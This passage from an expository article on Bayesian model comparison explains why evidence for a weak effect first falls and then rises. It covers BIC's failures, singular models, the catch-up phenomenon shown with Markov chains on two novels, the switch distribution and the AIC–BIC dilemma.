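Johnson and Rossell (2010), in *On the use of non‐local prior densities in Bayesian hypothesis tests*, showed that this asymmetry is common to many Bayesian tests and regarded it as a flaw. It arises because the flexible model gives substantial probability to effects very close to zero. No finite sample can separate "exactly zero" from "almost zero", so as the data rule out the larger effects, what remains of the flexible model predicts nearly the same thing as the null model. Each further measurement then gives only a tiny advantage to the null. If δ is 0.5, on the other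 hand, the null model predicts every measurement equally badly, and the evidence against it builds up at a steady rate. (Johnson and Rossell proposed priors that speed up the evidence for a true null; the choice of prior is a subject of its own.)

The steady rate is nearly impossible to improve on. *A Bayesian One-Sample Test for the Mean of Functional Data* (2026) cites the Chernoff–Stein lemma, a theorem from information theory about tests that compare the null with one specific effect and keep the false alarm rate below a fixed level. The chance that such a test misses the effect can shrink exponentially with n, but no faster.

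The linear growth also occurs when measurements aren't normal. Chatterjee, Maitra and Bhattacharya (2017), in *A Short Note on Almost Sure Convergence of Bayes Factors*, proved a general version that covers dependent measurements and cases where both models are wrong. Under some technical conditions, the log Bayes factor divided by n converges to the difference between the two models' distances from the truth. A model's distance is the average log ratio between the true probability of an observation and its probability under the closest version of the model. In the normal example, the limit is δ²/2. If the null is true, both models contain the truth and the limit is zero, which is consistent with evidence that grows only logarithmically.

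All these results describe what happens as the sample grows very large. Datta, Guha and colleagues (2025), in *On Bayes factor functions*, caution that the behaviour can be quite different in samples of realistic size. In particular, if δ is small compared with τ, the penalty can grow faster than the fit term at first, so the average evidence for a real effect falls before it rises.

### When parameters overlap

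Half of ln n per parameter is the right penalty only if the likelihood has a peak that narrows in every direction as data accumulate. Neural networks and many other models are singular, which means that different parameter values can give exactly the same predictions. For example, suppose that the mean of some normal measurements is a × b, where a and b each lie between −1 and 1, and that the true mean is 0. Every pair with a = 0 or b = 0 fits perfectly, so the best-fitting values form a cross instead of a point. With 10,000 measurements, any product within about 0.01 of zero fits well, and about 5.6% of the possible pairs qualify. If a and b were separate means that each had to be within 0.01 of zero, only 0.01% would qualify. Watanabe (2012), in *A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion*, explains that in singular models d/2, half the number of parameters, is replaced by a number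 usually written λ, which depends on the shape of the set of best-fitting values. For a small neural network with three parameters, λ is 3/4 instead of 3/2, so with n = 10,000 the penalty divides the marginal likelihood by about a thousand, where BIC would divide it by a million. For deep networks with ReLU units, a common building block, *Bayesian Free Energy of Deep ReLU Neural Network in Overparametrized Cases* (2023) gives an upper limit on λ that doesn't grow when the fitted network has more layers than it needs. Because λ depends on the true distribution, which nobody knows in practice, Watanabe proposed estimating the whole marginal likelihood from the data instead.

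### A hundred-sided die

BIC can also be badly wrong in a regular model with many parameters. Suppose a die has 100 faces, half with probability 1/200 each and half with probability 3/200 each. The null model is a fair die. The flexible model allows any 100 probabilities that add up to 1, with every such set equally plausible beforehand, so it has 99 free parameters.

The table compares the average log Bayes factor for this die with the value BIC would give. Positive values correctly favour the flexible model.

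| Rolls | Exact | BIC |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | −2 | −160 |
| 300 | −1 | −190 |
| 600 | 14 | −190 |
| 3,000 | 256 | 46 |

For the first few hundred rolls, the exact calculation barely favours either model, which is sensible when each face has come up only a few times. After that it reliably favours the right one. BIC favours the fair die by an enormous margin from early on, and in simulations of this die it switched to the right model only after around 3,000 rolls. In the same simulations, the two methods gave almost identical results for a coin that lands heads 60% of the time.

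This happens because the prior is narrow. A hundred probabilities that add up to 1 must average 0.01, so the prior on each is only about 0.01 wide. The first hundred rolls barely narrow it further, so the true penalty per parameter is still close to zero. BIC doesn't depend on the prior and has already subtracted 2.3 for each of the 99 parameters. The constants it drops add up to more than 200 on the logarithmic scale. They stay roughly the same as rolls accumulate, so BIC recovers only once the fit term has grown larger than they are.

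Laplace's approximation keeps those constants and agreed very well with the exact calculation in the simulations, although it gives no answer until every face has come up at least once. It isn't guaranteed to do so well with many parameters. According to *High-dimensional Laplace asymptotics up to the concentration threshold* (2026), the general upper bounds that mathematicians have proved on the error of the underlying bell-curve approximation are proportional to d/√n. With 100 parameters, such a bound starts to guarantee a small error only when n is well above 10,000.

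If a plot made with BIC shows the evidence for a real effect first plunging and then recovering, that pattern may be an artefact. For this die, BIC falls to about −190 before it rises again, while the exact log Bayes factor falls only to about −2.

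## Why does evidence for a weak effect first fall and then rise?

The initial fall can be an artefact of BIC, but when an effect is weak, an exact calculation can also show a fall that lasts for hundreds of observations, even with a single free parameter.

Suppose a coin keeps landing heads 55% of the time: 11 heads in 20 tosses, 55 in 100, 220 in 400 and so on. The exact formula for the coin gives these results:

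| Tosses | Heads | Bayes factor | Log BF10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 11 | 3.4 to 1 for the fair coin | −1.2 |
| 100 | 55 | 4.9 to 1 for the fair coin | −1.6 |
| 200 | 110 | 4.2 to 1 for the fair coin | −1.4 |
| 400 | 220 | 2.2 to 1 for the fair coin | −0.8 |
| 600 | 330 | about even | 0.0 |
| 1,000 | 550 | 5.9 to 1 for the flexible model | 1.8 |
| 2,000 | 1,100 | about 620 to 1 for the flexible model | 6.4 |

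The share of heads is the same in every row, but stopping at 100 tosses gives odds of almost 5 to 1 in favour of the fair coin, while stopping at 1,000 gives odds of almost 6 to 1 against it.

### A logarithm against a straight line

The log Bayes factor is the flexible model's gain in fit minus its penalty, and the two grow at different rates.

The gain comes from the best-fitting coin, which has a 55% chance of heads. Compared with a fair coin, it makes each head 1.1 times as probable and each tail 0.9 times as probable. If 55% of the tosses are heads, the average gain per toss on the log scale is

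0.55 × ln 1.1 + 0.45 × ln 0.9 = 0.0050.

The gain therefore rises linearly, by 1 for every 200 tosses. It rises slowly because the probabilities of heads and tails on any one toss are nearly the same for a fair coin and a 55% coin.

The penalty is close to ½ ln n − 0.22. It rises quickly at first and then more slowly, from 1.3 at 20 tosses to 2.1 at 100, 2.8 at 400 and 3.2 at 1,000. The gain at the same sample sizes is 0.1, 0.5, 2.0 and 5.0, so the flexible model is behind at 20, 100 and 400 tosses and ahead at 1,000.

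After n tosses, one more toss adds about 1/(2n) to the penalty, which is 0.05 after ten tosses, 0.005 after a hundred and 0.0005 after a thousand. The gain is always 0.005 per toss, so the evidence stops falling and starts to rise at about 100 tosses. For a coin that lands heads 60% of the time, the gain is 0.020 per toss, so the turning point comes at about 25 tosses, where the data favour the fair coin by 2.5 to 1.

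### Where the low point lies and how deep it is

A real coin with a 55% chance of heads would not land heads exactly 55% of the time at every stage. To allow for chance, we can go back to the normal measurements, with true effect δ and prior scale τ, and ask what happens on average over many studies of the same size. We already have the exact average:

average log BF10 = ½ (1 + nδ²) × nτ²/(1 + nτ²) − ½ ln(1 + nτ²).

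The factor 1 + nδ² is the average of z². The 1 comes from noise, which the flexible model can fit even when there is no effect.

Two abbreviations make the formula easier to handle. Let u = 1 + nτ², which starts at 1 and grows with the sample, and let r = δ²/τ², which is small if the effect is small by the standards of the prior. Then

average log BF10 = ½ [1 − 2r + ru − (1 − r)/u − ln u].

The slope of this expression as u grows is

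(u − 1) × (ru − 1 + r) / (2u²).

Once there are any data, u − 1 and u² are positive, so the slope has the same sign as ru − 1 + r. It is negative while u is below (1 − r)/r and positive once u is above that value.

- There is a falling stretch only if (1 − r)/r is greater than 1, the value at which u starts. That requires r to be less than one half, which means that δ is less than τ/√2, or about 0.71τ.
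- The low point is at u = (1 − r)/r, which works out as n = 1/δ² − 2/τ².
- Putting this value of u back into the formula gives the lowest average log BF10, which is 1 − 2r − ½ ln((1 − r)/r).

"Weak" here means weak relative to the prior. A normal prior gives a 52% probability to effects smaller than the threshold of 0.71τ, so under the flexible model's prior about half of all effects would produce an initial fall. For some of these, the low point comes before the second measurement, so nobody would notice it.

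The term 2/τ² is usually tiny compared with 1/δ², so the location of the low point depends almost entirely on the effect size δ. The standard error of an average of n measurements is 1/√n, which equals δ when n is 1/δ². The evidence therefore stops falling at about the sample size where the standard error equals the effect size.

The depth of the dip depends on the ratio of τ to δ. When δ is much smaller than τ, the average BF01 at the low point is close to τ/(2.72 × δ). For a given effect, doubling the prior scale τ then roughly doubles the odds for the null at the low point, but hardly changes the sample size at which it occurs.

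For example, if δ = 0.1 and τ = 1, then r is 0.01 and the low point is at n = 100 − 2 = 98. This effect is about the same size as the 55% coin's, because the coin is off by 0.05 and a single fair toss, counted as 0 or 1, has a standard deviation of 0.5. At the low point, the average log BF10 is 0.98 − ½ ln 99 = −1.32, which corresponds to 3.7 to 1 in favour of the null model. If there were no effect, the average at 98 measurements would correspond to 6.1 to 1 in favour of the null. With the effect, the average returns to even odds at about 530 measurements and reaches 10 to 1 for the effect at about 1,060.

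The next table gives the same quantities for other effects, all with τ = 1. Every odds figure is an average on the log scale, converted back to odds.

| True effect (δ) | Measurements at the low point | Odds for the null at the low point | Measurements to get back to even | Measurements to reach 10 to 1 for the effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.05 | 4 | 29 |
| 0.3 | 9 | 1.4 | 27 | 91 |
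| 0.2 | 23 | 2.0 | 89 | 227 |
| 0.1 | 98 | 3.7 | 530 | 1,060 |
| 0.05 | 398 | 7.4 | 2,770 | 4,840 |

For an effect of 0.5, the fall is too small to matter. For an effect of 0.05, a researcher with 400 measurements should expect fairly strong evidence for the wrong model, and would need about seven times as many measurements before the expected evidence again favours neither model.

While a sample is too small to reveal the effect, BF01 grows roughly as it does when the null model is true. *Bayesian sample size determination for multi-site replication studies* (2023) credits a 2011 paper by the statistician Philip Dawid with the result that evidence accumulates slowly for a true null and quickly for a real effect, and remarks that few papers take this into account. The result matters for planning, because a researcher who sees BF01 climb steadily may not yet have enough data for the effect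 to show.

### Scatter between studies

Results vary a lot between studies, which averages don't show. According to the research-methods blog Data Colada, researchers conventionally say that data clearly support one model over another if the data are at least three times as probable under that model. The table below applies this convention to studies of an effect of 0.1, with τ = 1. Across these studies, z follows a bell curve centred on 0.1 × √n with standard deviation 1.

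| Measurements | BF01 above 3 | Neither | BF10 above 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 61% | 36% | 3% |
| 98 | 71% | 24% | 5% |
| 530 | 39% | 34% | 27% |
| 1,060 | 14% | 27% | 59% |
| 2,000 | 2% | 7% | 91% |

At the low point, 71% of studies would clearly support the null model even though the effect is real, and 5% would clearly support the effect. At 530 measurements, the average evidence favours neither model, but only a third of studies are inconclusive. Among the rest, more support the null model than the effect.

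A result of BF01 above 3 at 98 measurements is also poor evidence against an effect of exactly 0.1. Such a result occurs in 88% of studies if there is no effect and in 71% if the effect is 0.1, so it is only about 1.2 times as probable when there is no effect. This is partly because the sample is too small for any method to detect the effect reliably. A conventional significance test at the 5% level would miss it in 83% of studies of this size. But that test would only fail to reject the null model, whereas the Bayes factor would favour it.

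The average log Bayes factor and the Bayes factor in a typical study both fall at first, but the ordinary average of BF10 never does. At 98 measurements, the log Bayes factors average −1.32, or 3.7 to 1 for the null, and the median study gives 5.8 to 1 for the null. The ordinary average of BF10 over all studies is exp(n²δ²τ²/2), which is about 7 × 10²⁰ in favour of the effect. Nearly all of this average comes from samples that nobody will ever see, whose means lie close to 98 standard errors from zero.

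The standard deviation of the log Bayes factor also grows with sample size. In this example it is 1.2 at 98 measurements and 3.3 at 1,060, where the average is only 2.3. For large samples the standard deviation is approximately δ√n, while the average grows in proportion to n. The average therefore eventually exceeds the standard deviation, but not until well after the low point.

Scatter of this size also occurs outside simple textbook models. In *When tension is just a fluctuation*, Joachimi, Köhlinger and colleagues (2021) measured it for a cosmological survey that maps matter by how its gravity distorts images of distant galaxies. They tested whether one slice of the survey agreed with the others. The simpler model used one set of seven parameters for all 130 data points, and the flexible model gave that slice its own set. They simulated the data 100 times with no disagreement built in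 and calculated both marginal likelihoods each time. Each log marginal likelihood had a standard deviation of 7.9, but the two were almost perfectly correlated because the same noise entered both. Their difference, the log Bayes factor, had a standard deviation of 1.25, close to the value for the weak effect above.

Joachimi and colleagues then shifted the slice so far that the flexible model won by about 23 on the log scale. The standard deviation rose to 7.3, a factor of more than 1,000 in the odds, but with such a large margin the scatter would hardly ever change which model won. They note that considering scatter over imaginary repetitions goes beyond a purely Bayesian approach, which uses only the observed data. Someone deciding how large a study to run has no observed data yet, so they need to know the scatter.

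The fall itself also shows up in simulations made for planning experiments. *Designing translational animal experiments by Bayesian MAP approaches* (2023) simulated comparisons between two groups of animals. With a small effect of 0.3, most of the Bayes factors favoured the null model, and with larger groups their distribution peaked further towards the null than with five animals per group. This is what the normal formula would lead us to expect. With two groups, the difference between the averages has twice the variance, so it takes twice as many animals in each group. If the effect is 0.3 standard deviations and τ is 1, the low point comes at about 18 animals per group, and an experiment with five is well inside the falling stretch. (The simulations used different priors, so the number 18 is only a rough guide.)

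### More than one extra parameter

The discussion so far concerns a single unknown effect. Marrelec and Giron (2025), in *An Inferential Measure of Dependence Between Two Systems Using Bayesian Model Comparison*, reached the same conclusion for a much wider class of models. Researchers in biomedical imaging often want to know whether two signals, such as those from two regions of the brain, depend on each other. Marrelec and Giron compare a model in which the signals are independent with one in which they are dependent, and propose the posterior probability of the dependent model as the measure of dependence. Any increasing function of this probability would also work, and they mostly use the log posterior odds, which equal the log Bayes factor when the prior odds are even.

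They begin with the case in which neither model has free parameters, so each fully specifies the distribution of the data. If the dependent model is true, the average log Bayes factor rises by the same amount with every observation, including the first, so there is no initial fall. When the two models agree about each signal taken separately, this amount is the mutual information, a standard measure of how much knowing one signal reduces uncertainty about the other. Similarly, if we knew that the effect was either 0 or exactly 0.1, and it was in fact 0.1, the average log Bayes factor would rise by 0.005 per measurement from the start.

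The fall can appear once the dependent model has parameters that the data must determine. Marrelec and Giron derive it for nested models in three steps:

1. As with BIC, the log Bayes factor is the log likelihood ratio between the two best fits, minus ½ (D1 − D0) ln N, plus a remainder that stays bounded. Here N is the number of observations, and D1 and D0 are the numbers of parameters in the dependent and independent models.
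2. In large samples, twice the log likelihood ratio averages (D1 − D0) + Nλ. The number λ (lambda) measures how far the true parameters are from independence, relative to how precisely one observation can determine them. It is zero if the signals are independent. The term D1 − D0 is the contribution of noise, like the 1 in the average of z².
3. The average log Bayes factor is therefore Nλ/2 − ½ (D1 − D0) ln N, plus a bounded remainder.

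This is again a straight line minus a logarithm. If we ignore the remainder, it is lowest at

N0 = (D1 − D0)/λ.

(Their supplement prints the numerator as D1 − D2, which must be a slip, since the models are numbered 0 and 1.) The normal measurements have one extra parameter and λ = δ², so N0 = 1/δ². The exact answer was 1/δ² − 2/τ². The two differ because the approximation leaves out the prior.

According to the formula, the low point comes at a larger sample size when the dependent model has more extra parameters. Suppose two signals, each a single number per observation, have a correlation of 0.1. The dependent model then has one extra parameter, λ is about 0.01, and the low point comes at about 100 observations. If each signal instead consists of three numbers, the dependent model has nine correlations to determine, and with the same mutual information the low point comes at about 900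 observations.

With many parameters, however, the formula can predict a fall that doesn't happen. For the hundred-sided die, it gives a low point at about 380 rolls. BIC is lowest there, but the exact log Bayes factor is already rising. The remainder in the formula is bounded, but it can be large, and in small samples it can change as quickly as the other terms. So the derivation establishes an initial fall only if the approximation is already good at N0. Marrelec and Giron write that the average "may first decrease before it increases", and they warn that large-sample results may be of limited use for complex models with many parameters.

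### Four simulations

Marrelec and Giron then simulated four kinds of data, with 1,000 samples for each combination of settings in the first three and 100 noisy versions of each trajectory in the fourth.

The first simulation used two normal variables with a correlation between −0.9 and 0.9, observed with added noise in samples of 20 to 500 pairs. When the correlation was zero, the log Bayes factor was mostly negative and fell roughly logarithmically as the sample grew. When it wasn't zero, the log Bayes factor was mostly positive and rose roughly linearly. Strong correlations dominate this pattern, and their low point would come before the smallest sample. Only correlations of about 0.1 and 0.2 should have a low point within the range of sample sizes, at about 100 and 25 pairs respectively if there is little noise.

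Noise moved the evidence towards zero in either case, the opposite of what more data did. We can work out from their model that noise with the same variance as the signal halves the correlation between the observed values. A correlation of 0.1 then looks like 0.05, and the low point moves from about 100 pairs to about 400.

The evidence did not fall at first in the second simulation because neither model had a parameter to estimate. The dependent model treated both variables as noisy copies of one hidden quantity, while the independent model treated each as a noisy copy of its own, and all the variances were known. The evidence grew in a straight line whichever model was true, as it does with completely specified distributions.

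The third simulation linked two variables with skewed distributions through a copula, a function that makes variables dependent without changing the distribution of either one. When the variables were dependent, the log Bayes factor was positive and increased with sample size over the range tested, 20 to 100.

The initial fall appeared in the fourth simulation, which used a pair of Rössler oscillators. A Rössler oscillator is a set of three equations whose solution cycles without ever exactly repeating, and it is often used to test methods that look for links between chaotic systems. Marrelec and Giron coupled the two oscillators in both directions, with a strength from 0 to 1, recorded 10, 20 or 50 points at one-second intervals, and added noise. The evidence for a link generally grew with the number of points and the strength of the coupling. But when the coupling was weak and the noise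 strong, the evidence could first fall and then rise as the number of points increased.

The theory predicts a late low point for this combination, because weak coupling and strong noise both make λ small. The simulation is fairly weak evidence for the theory, though. It used only three recording lengths, so a fall followed by a rise means that the middle one scored lowest. Marrelec and Giron also calculated these Bayes factors with BIC, which can exaggerate an early fall. And the derivation assumes independent observations, whereas these oscillators take about six and a half seconds to complete a cycle, so points one second apart are closely related. The exact results for normal measurements support the initial fall much more strongly than this simulation does.

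### Brain waves and the turning point

Their last example comes from electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity from the scalp. Suppose a person hears the same sound once in each of many trials. In some experiments the sound resets the rhythm of a brain wave, so that the wave is at a similar point in its cycle, or phase, after the sound in every trial. If the sound doesn't reset the rhythm, the phase is random from trial to trial.

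Researchers usually measure this with inter-trial phase coherence. We can picture each trial's phase as an arrow of length 1 on a clock face. The coherence R is the length of the average arrow. It is 1 if all the arrows point the same way, and close to 0 if they point in all directions and cancel out.

Marrelec and Giron compare two models of the phases. The independent model makes every phase equally probable. The dependent model uses the von Mises distribution, a kind of bell curve for angles, and has two unknown parameters: the direction in which the phases cluster and how tightly they cluster (κ, kappa). The prior makes all directions equally probable and gives κ a density of κ/(1 + κ²)^(3/2). The Bayes factor is then

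BF10 = ∫ [κ/(1 + κ²)^(3/2)] × [I0(NRκ) / I0(κ)^N] dκ,

where N is the number of trials and I0 is a standard function, the modified Bessel function of order zero. The data enter only through N and R. Marrelec and Giron therefore evaluated the formula for many values of N and R without analysing any recordings, although they call this a real-life application.

For a fixed number of trials N, the evidence always increased with R. For a fixed R, it decreased with N when R was about 0.1 or less, and increased when R was about 0.3 or more. In between, it first decreased and then increased. For small R, the evidence also eventually increases, but a short range of N may not include the turning point.

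An approximation shows where the turning point lies. When R is small and N is large, BF10 is close to (2/N) × exp(NR²), so its logarithm is approximately

NR² − ln N + ln 2.

Here the straight line has slope R², and the logarithm has a coefficient of 1 instead of one half because there are two extra parameters. The two terms grow at the same rate when N is 1/R², which is 100 trials for R = 0.1. Including the prior, which the approximation neglects, brings the exact figure slightly below 100. At 100 trials, the exact formula gives odds of about 20 to 1 in favour of random phases. If R stays at 0.1, the odds return to even at around 570 trials.

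Marrelec and Giron write that N0, the number of trials at the turning point, is "smaller than, yet close to" 1/√N. This is a mistake, because N0 is a number of trials and 1/√N is never more than 1. The curve they plot is R = 1/√N, or N = 1/R², so N0 should be compared with 1/R². The approximation above agrees with this corrected comparison.

If the phases are random, the arrows don't cancel perfectly, and R is typically about 1/√N. So the evidence for a weak effect stops falling and starts to rise at around the point where the observed coherence is as large as chance alone would produce. Similarly, in the normal case, the evidence turns when the standard error has shrunk to the size of the effect.

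Marrelec and Giron interpret the initial fall as a compromise between the strength of the dependence and parsimony, which fits the usual view of Bayesian inference as a quantitative form of Occam's razor. They say it is still unclear how the fall fits into their framework, in which the measure of dependence should ideally rise with more data whenever the dependence is real. They also warn that a value that is low or falling in a small data set might become high and rising with more data.

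Parsimony explains why there is a penalty but not why the evidence falls and then rises, because the dependent model has the same number of parameters after ten observations as after ten thousand. The penalty added by each new observation shrinks in proportion to 1/n, because each one provides less new information about the parameters. If the effect is real, the support each observation adds for the dependent model stays the same. The evidence for the effect therefore falls while each new observation provides more information about the parameters than about the difference between the models, and then rises.

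## Why does the true model predict worse at first?

A Bayes factor summarises a whole sample in one number, but we can also compute it one observation at a time to see which observations count against a weak effect and why later ones count in its favour.

### A Bayes factor as a running score

The chain rule of probability lets us write a marginal likelihood as the probability of the first observation, times the probability of the second given the first, times the probability of the third given the first two, and so on. Under the flexible coin model, the first toss lands heads with probability 1/2. After k heads in n tosses, the next toss lands heads with probability (k + 1)/(n + 2), a formula named after Pierre-Simon Laplace. Two heads in a row therefore have probability 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3, and a head followed by a tail has probability 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/6. Averaging over θ gave the same values.

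Each factor is a forecast that uses only the earlier tosses. If we score each forecast by the logarithm of the probability it gave to the toss that followed, a model's log marginal likelihood is its total score, and log BF10 is the flexible model's total minus the null model's. In 1984 Philip Dawid proposed assessing statistical methods by forecasts of this kind and called the approach "prequential", a blend of "predictive" and "sequential".

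For the coin that lands heads 55% of the time, the second toss matches the first with probability 50.5%. The fair coin model gives a match a probability of 50%, but the flexible model gives it 66.7%, because a single toss changes its forecast a lot. If the tosses match, the flexible model gains ln(4/3), or 0.29, in log probability over the fair coin model. If they differ, it loses ln(3/2), or 0.41, so on average it loses 0.055.

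The flexible model allows for the coin's true chance of heads, but has to estimate it from the tosses so far. Its estimate is typically off by about 0.13 after 10 tosses, 0.05 after 100 and 0.016 after 1,000. The fair coin model's forecast is always off by 0.05. The flexible model therefore forecasts worse until about 100 tosses and better after that, which is why the evidence for this coin stopped falling at about 100 tosses.

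### The balance at each observation

For normal measurements with standard deviation 1, a forecast's score is minus half the squared distance between the forecast and the measurement, apart from a constant. The null model always forecasts zero. If the true effect is δ, its squared distance averages 1 + δ², where the 1 comes from noise. Now suppose that the flexible model forecasts the average of the n measurements so far. This average misses δ by a squared distance of 1/n on average, so the forecast misses the next measurement by 1 + 1/n. The null model's average gain on the next measurement is half the difference:

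½ × (1/n − δ²).

Van Erven, Grünwald and de Rooij (2011) derive this balance in *Catching Up Faster by Switching Sooner* and note that a Bayesian forecast with a normal prior of standard deviation 1 changes it only by terms of order 1/n². So estimating the effect adds about 1/(2n) to the flexible model's loss per measurement, while ignoring it adds δ²/2 to the null model's loss every time. These two losses are equal at n = 1/δ², which is also where the low point lies. The sum of 1/(2n) over all the measurements is about ½ ln n, the familiar Occam penalty for one parameter, so the penalty is the accumulated loss from forecasting with imperfect estimates.

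After the low point, the flexible model forecasts better but still has a deficit to make up. If δ is 0.1 and τ is 1, it forecasts better from about 100 measurements onwards, yet the average evidence returns to even only at about 530. At 300 measurements, the average still favours the null model by 2.4 to 1, although the flexible model should forecast the 301st measurement better. Van Erven and colleagues estimate the catch-up point as the sample size at which (ln n)/n falls below δ², which is about 650 for this effect. Their estimate is a little late because it ignores the constant terms. (Their text says that the posterior favours the flexible model in this interval while the null model predicts better. Their own formulas show the reverse.)

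The same balance holds for other distributions. *Adaptive Sequential Change Detection using Mixtures of Predictive Distributions* (2026) studies tests that watch a stream of data and raise an alarm when its distribution changes. The average gain from one new observation is the old distribution's divergence from the true one minus the forecaster's average divergence from the true one, where divergence is the average log ratio of the true probability to the forecast probability. For the normal measurements, these two divergences are δ²/2 and about 1/(2n). If nothing has changed, the old distribution's divergence is zero, so no forecaster can gain on average.

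### Two novels

With one unknown parameter, the deficit is a few units on the log scale. It can be much larger when the flexible model has many parameters, as van Erven, Grünwald and de Rooij (2008) showed in *Catching Up Faster by Switching Sooner*, using the text of Oscar Wilde's *The Picture of Dorian Gray*.

Van Erven and colleagues treated each character of the book as one observation and compared two Markov chains. The first-order chain predicts each character from the one before it, and the second-order chain uses the two before it. Both started with uniform priors on the probabilities of the next character. Scores are in bits (base-2 logarithms), so a lead of one bit doubles the odds.

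The first-order chain predicted better for about the first 100,000 characters and built up a lead of about 40,000 bits. After that the second-order chain predicted better, but it needed until about character 310,000 to make up the deficit. Their 2011 paper repeats the comparison with Lewis Carroll's *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*:

| | *Dorian Gray* | *Alice* |
|---|---|---|
| First-order chain predicts better until about character | 100,000 | 26,000 |
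| Its largest lead | 40,000 bits | 7,200 bits |
| Second-order chain catches up at about character | 310,000 | 58,000 |

Van Erven and colleagues call this the catch-up phenomenon. At character 100,000 of *Dorian Gray*, the Bayes factor favours the first-order chain by 2^40,000 to 1, but from then on the second-order chain predicts better.

The second-order chain predicts worse at first because it has many more parameters to estimate. *Alice* contains 84 different symbols, including capitals, spaces and punctuation. The first-order chain needs a probability distribution for the character that follows each symbol, which makes 84 × 83 = 6,972 parameters. The second-order chain needs one for each pair of symbols, which makes 84² × 83 = 585,648. When a pair comes up for the first time, the second-order chain gives all 84 symbols the same probability. Even if "th" had occurred 84 times and "e"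 had followed every time, the chain would give "e" a probability of only 85/168, or about one half. The first-order chain has only 84 distributions to estimate, so it soon has many examples for each.

BIC penalises the extra parameters far too heavily, as it did with the hundred-sided die. By the end of *Alice* it would subtract about 5 million bits for them, but even a forecaster that always gave all 84 symbols equal probability would lose only about 1.1 million bits on the entire book. BIC would therefore favour the first-order chain throughout.

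Neither chain is a realistic model of English prose, as van Erven and colleagues stress, and a Bayesian who believed these priors would have bet heavily against such a reversal. But the experiment shows how a posterior probability can mislead someone making forecasts. The posterior odds depend on each model's total score so far, while the best model for the next character is the one whose score is currently growing faster. In *Alice*, the first-order chain's lead stops growing at character 26,000, but the posterior odds don't favour the second-order chain until that lead reaches zero at 58,000.

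Bayesian model averaging, which weights each model's forecast by its posterior probability, doesn't help. With even prior odds, its total score is guaranteed to be no more than one bit below the better model's, but switching from the first-order to the second-order chain at the right moment would have beaten both models by 7,200 bits.

### The switch distribution

Van Erven and colleagues therefore proposed the switch distribution, which is a Bayesian average over sequences of models. It works as follows:

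1. List every possible plan for using the models, for example "first-order chain up to character 25,999, then second-order chain". A plan can contain any number of switches, at any times.
2. Give each plan a prior probability. In the 2011 paper, a plan with m stages has a factor of 2^(−m), a first switch at observation t has a factor of 1/(t(t − 1)), and each stage is equally likely to use any of the models.
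3. Forecast each observation under each plan with the model that the plan uses at that point. The model bases its forecast on all the earlier data, including data from before the switch.
4. Update the probabilities of the plans with Bayes' theorem, and average their forecasts.

Ordinary model averaging is the special case that puts all the prior probability on plans without a switch. The 2011 prior puts half on those plans, so the switch distribution scores at most one bit below ordinary averaging.

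The potential gain is much larger. A plan for *Alice* with a single switch at character 26,000 has a prior probability of about 2^(−33) and beats both models by about 7,200 bits. Because the switch distribution averages over all plans, it scores at most about 33 bits below this one. In the experiment, the switch distribution began to forecast like the second-order chain almost as soon as that chain began to predict better.

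A short algorithm gives the same result as listing all the plans, which would be impossible. It keeps two weights for each model, one for plans that will switch again and one for plans that have made their last switch. After each observation, it multiplies both weights by the probability the model gave to that observation. It then takes a small share of the weight on plans that will switch again, roughly 1/n after n observations, and redistributes it among all the models. Part of this share goes to plans that will now stay with their model for good. This redistribution keeps the second-order chain's weight from falling thousands of bits behind, so the chain can recover quickly once it predicts better. The running time is proportional to the number of observations times the number of models, about the same as for AIC or BIC.

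A plan that switches from the simple model to the flexible one describes only which model forecasts best at each sample size. The switch doesn't mean that the source of the data changed. Van der Pas and Grünwald (2014), in *Almost the Best of Three Worlds*, emphasise that the data may come from the flexible model from the start.

### Finding the true model or predicting well

The catch-up phenomenon also explains an old disagreement between two ways of choosing a model. For each parameter, the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which Hirotugu Akaike published in the 1970s, subtracts 1 from the best-fit log likelihood, while BIC subtracts ½ ln n.

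For the normal measurements, fitting the effect instead of fixing it at zero raises the maximum log-likelihood by ½(1 + nδ²) on average. This exceeds AIC's penalty of 1 once n is greater than 1/δ², which is 100 measurements for an effect of 0.1. So AIC on average starts to favour the flexible model at the same sample size where that model starts to forecast better. BIC on average starts to favour it only when its later forecasts have made up for its worse early ones, at about 530 measurements.

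When there is no effect, AIC wrongly chooses the flexible model in about 16% of samples, however large they are, whereas BIC does so less and less often as the samples grow. *Consistency of the Bayesian Information Criterion for Model Selection* (2026) gives a general reason in a study of factor analysis, which explains many measured variables by a few hidden ones. A model with unnecessary parameters always fits a little better than the right one. As data accumulate, this advantage fluctuates, and its peaks can grow like ln(ln n). BIC's penalty grows fast enough to outweigh these peaks, but a constant penalty like AIC's does not.

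Statisticians call the choice between the two the AIC–BIC dilemma. BIC is consistent, meaning that it selects the true model given enough data, while AIC usually predicts better. Some have suggested the two goals are incompatible. Van Erven and colleagues argue that a psychologist studying how reaction times depend on age and sex often can't say which goal matters more, and would like one method that achieves both.

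They proved in 2008 that the switch distribution is consistent under conditions only slightly stronger than those for Bayes factors. If one of the models is true, the probability of using it for the next forecast tends to 1 as data accumulate. This happens because the prior gives positive probability to plans that switch a few times and then stay with one model for ever. Earlier algorithms for following the best of several forecasters lacked this property because their designers expected the source of the data to keep changing.

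Van Erven and colleagues measured prediction by total loss, which adds up how much worse a method does on average at each observation than a forecaster who knows the true distribution. When a histogram is used to estimate a smooth density, the best number of bins grows roughly in proportion to n^(1/3), where n is the number of observations, and each increase brings a new catch-up. They proved that the switch distribution's total loss grows at the best possible worst-case rate, in proportion to n^(1/3). An earlier theorem suggests that Bayesian model averaging is worse by a factor of (log n)^(2/3), but they had no formal proof of this. A rule that always uses n^(1/3) bins also achieves the best rate, but it keeps adding bins even when the true density is flat and one bin is enough.

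The 2011 paper generalises this result. When none of the models is exactly true, the worst-case total loss of one version of the switch distribution eventually grows no faster than that of any rule for selecting among the models, including AIC.

### What no consistent method can do

These theorems do not contradict a 2005 result by the statistician Yuhong Yang, who showed for linear regression that no consistent method can have the best possible worst-case accuracy. Yang considered the loss at a single sample size, with the least favourable effect for that size, while van Erven and colleagues fixed one true distribution and added up the losses over all sample sizes.

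The normal measurements show where Yang's limit comes from. A consistent method has to require stronger evidence as n grows, or it would keep choosing the flexible model when there is no effect. A Bayes factor tends to ignore effects for which nδ² is below about ln n. Ignoring an effect at that threshold adds about (ln n)/(2n) to the loss on the next forecast, while estimating it adds 1/(2n). The ratio of these losses, ln n, grows without limit.

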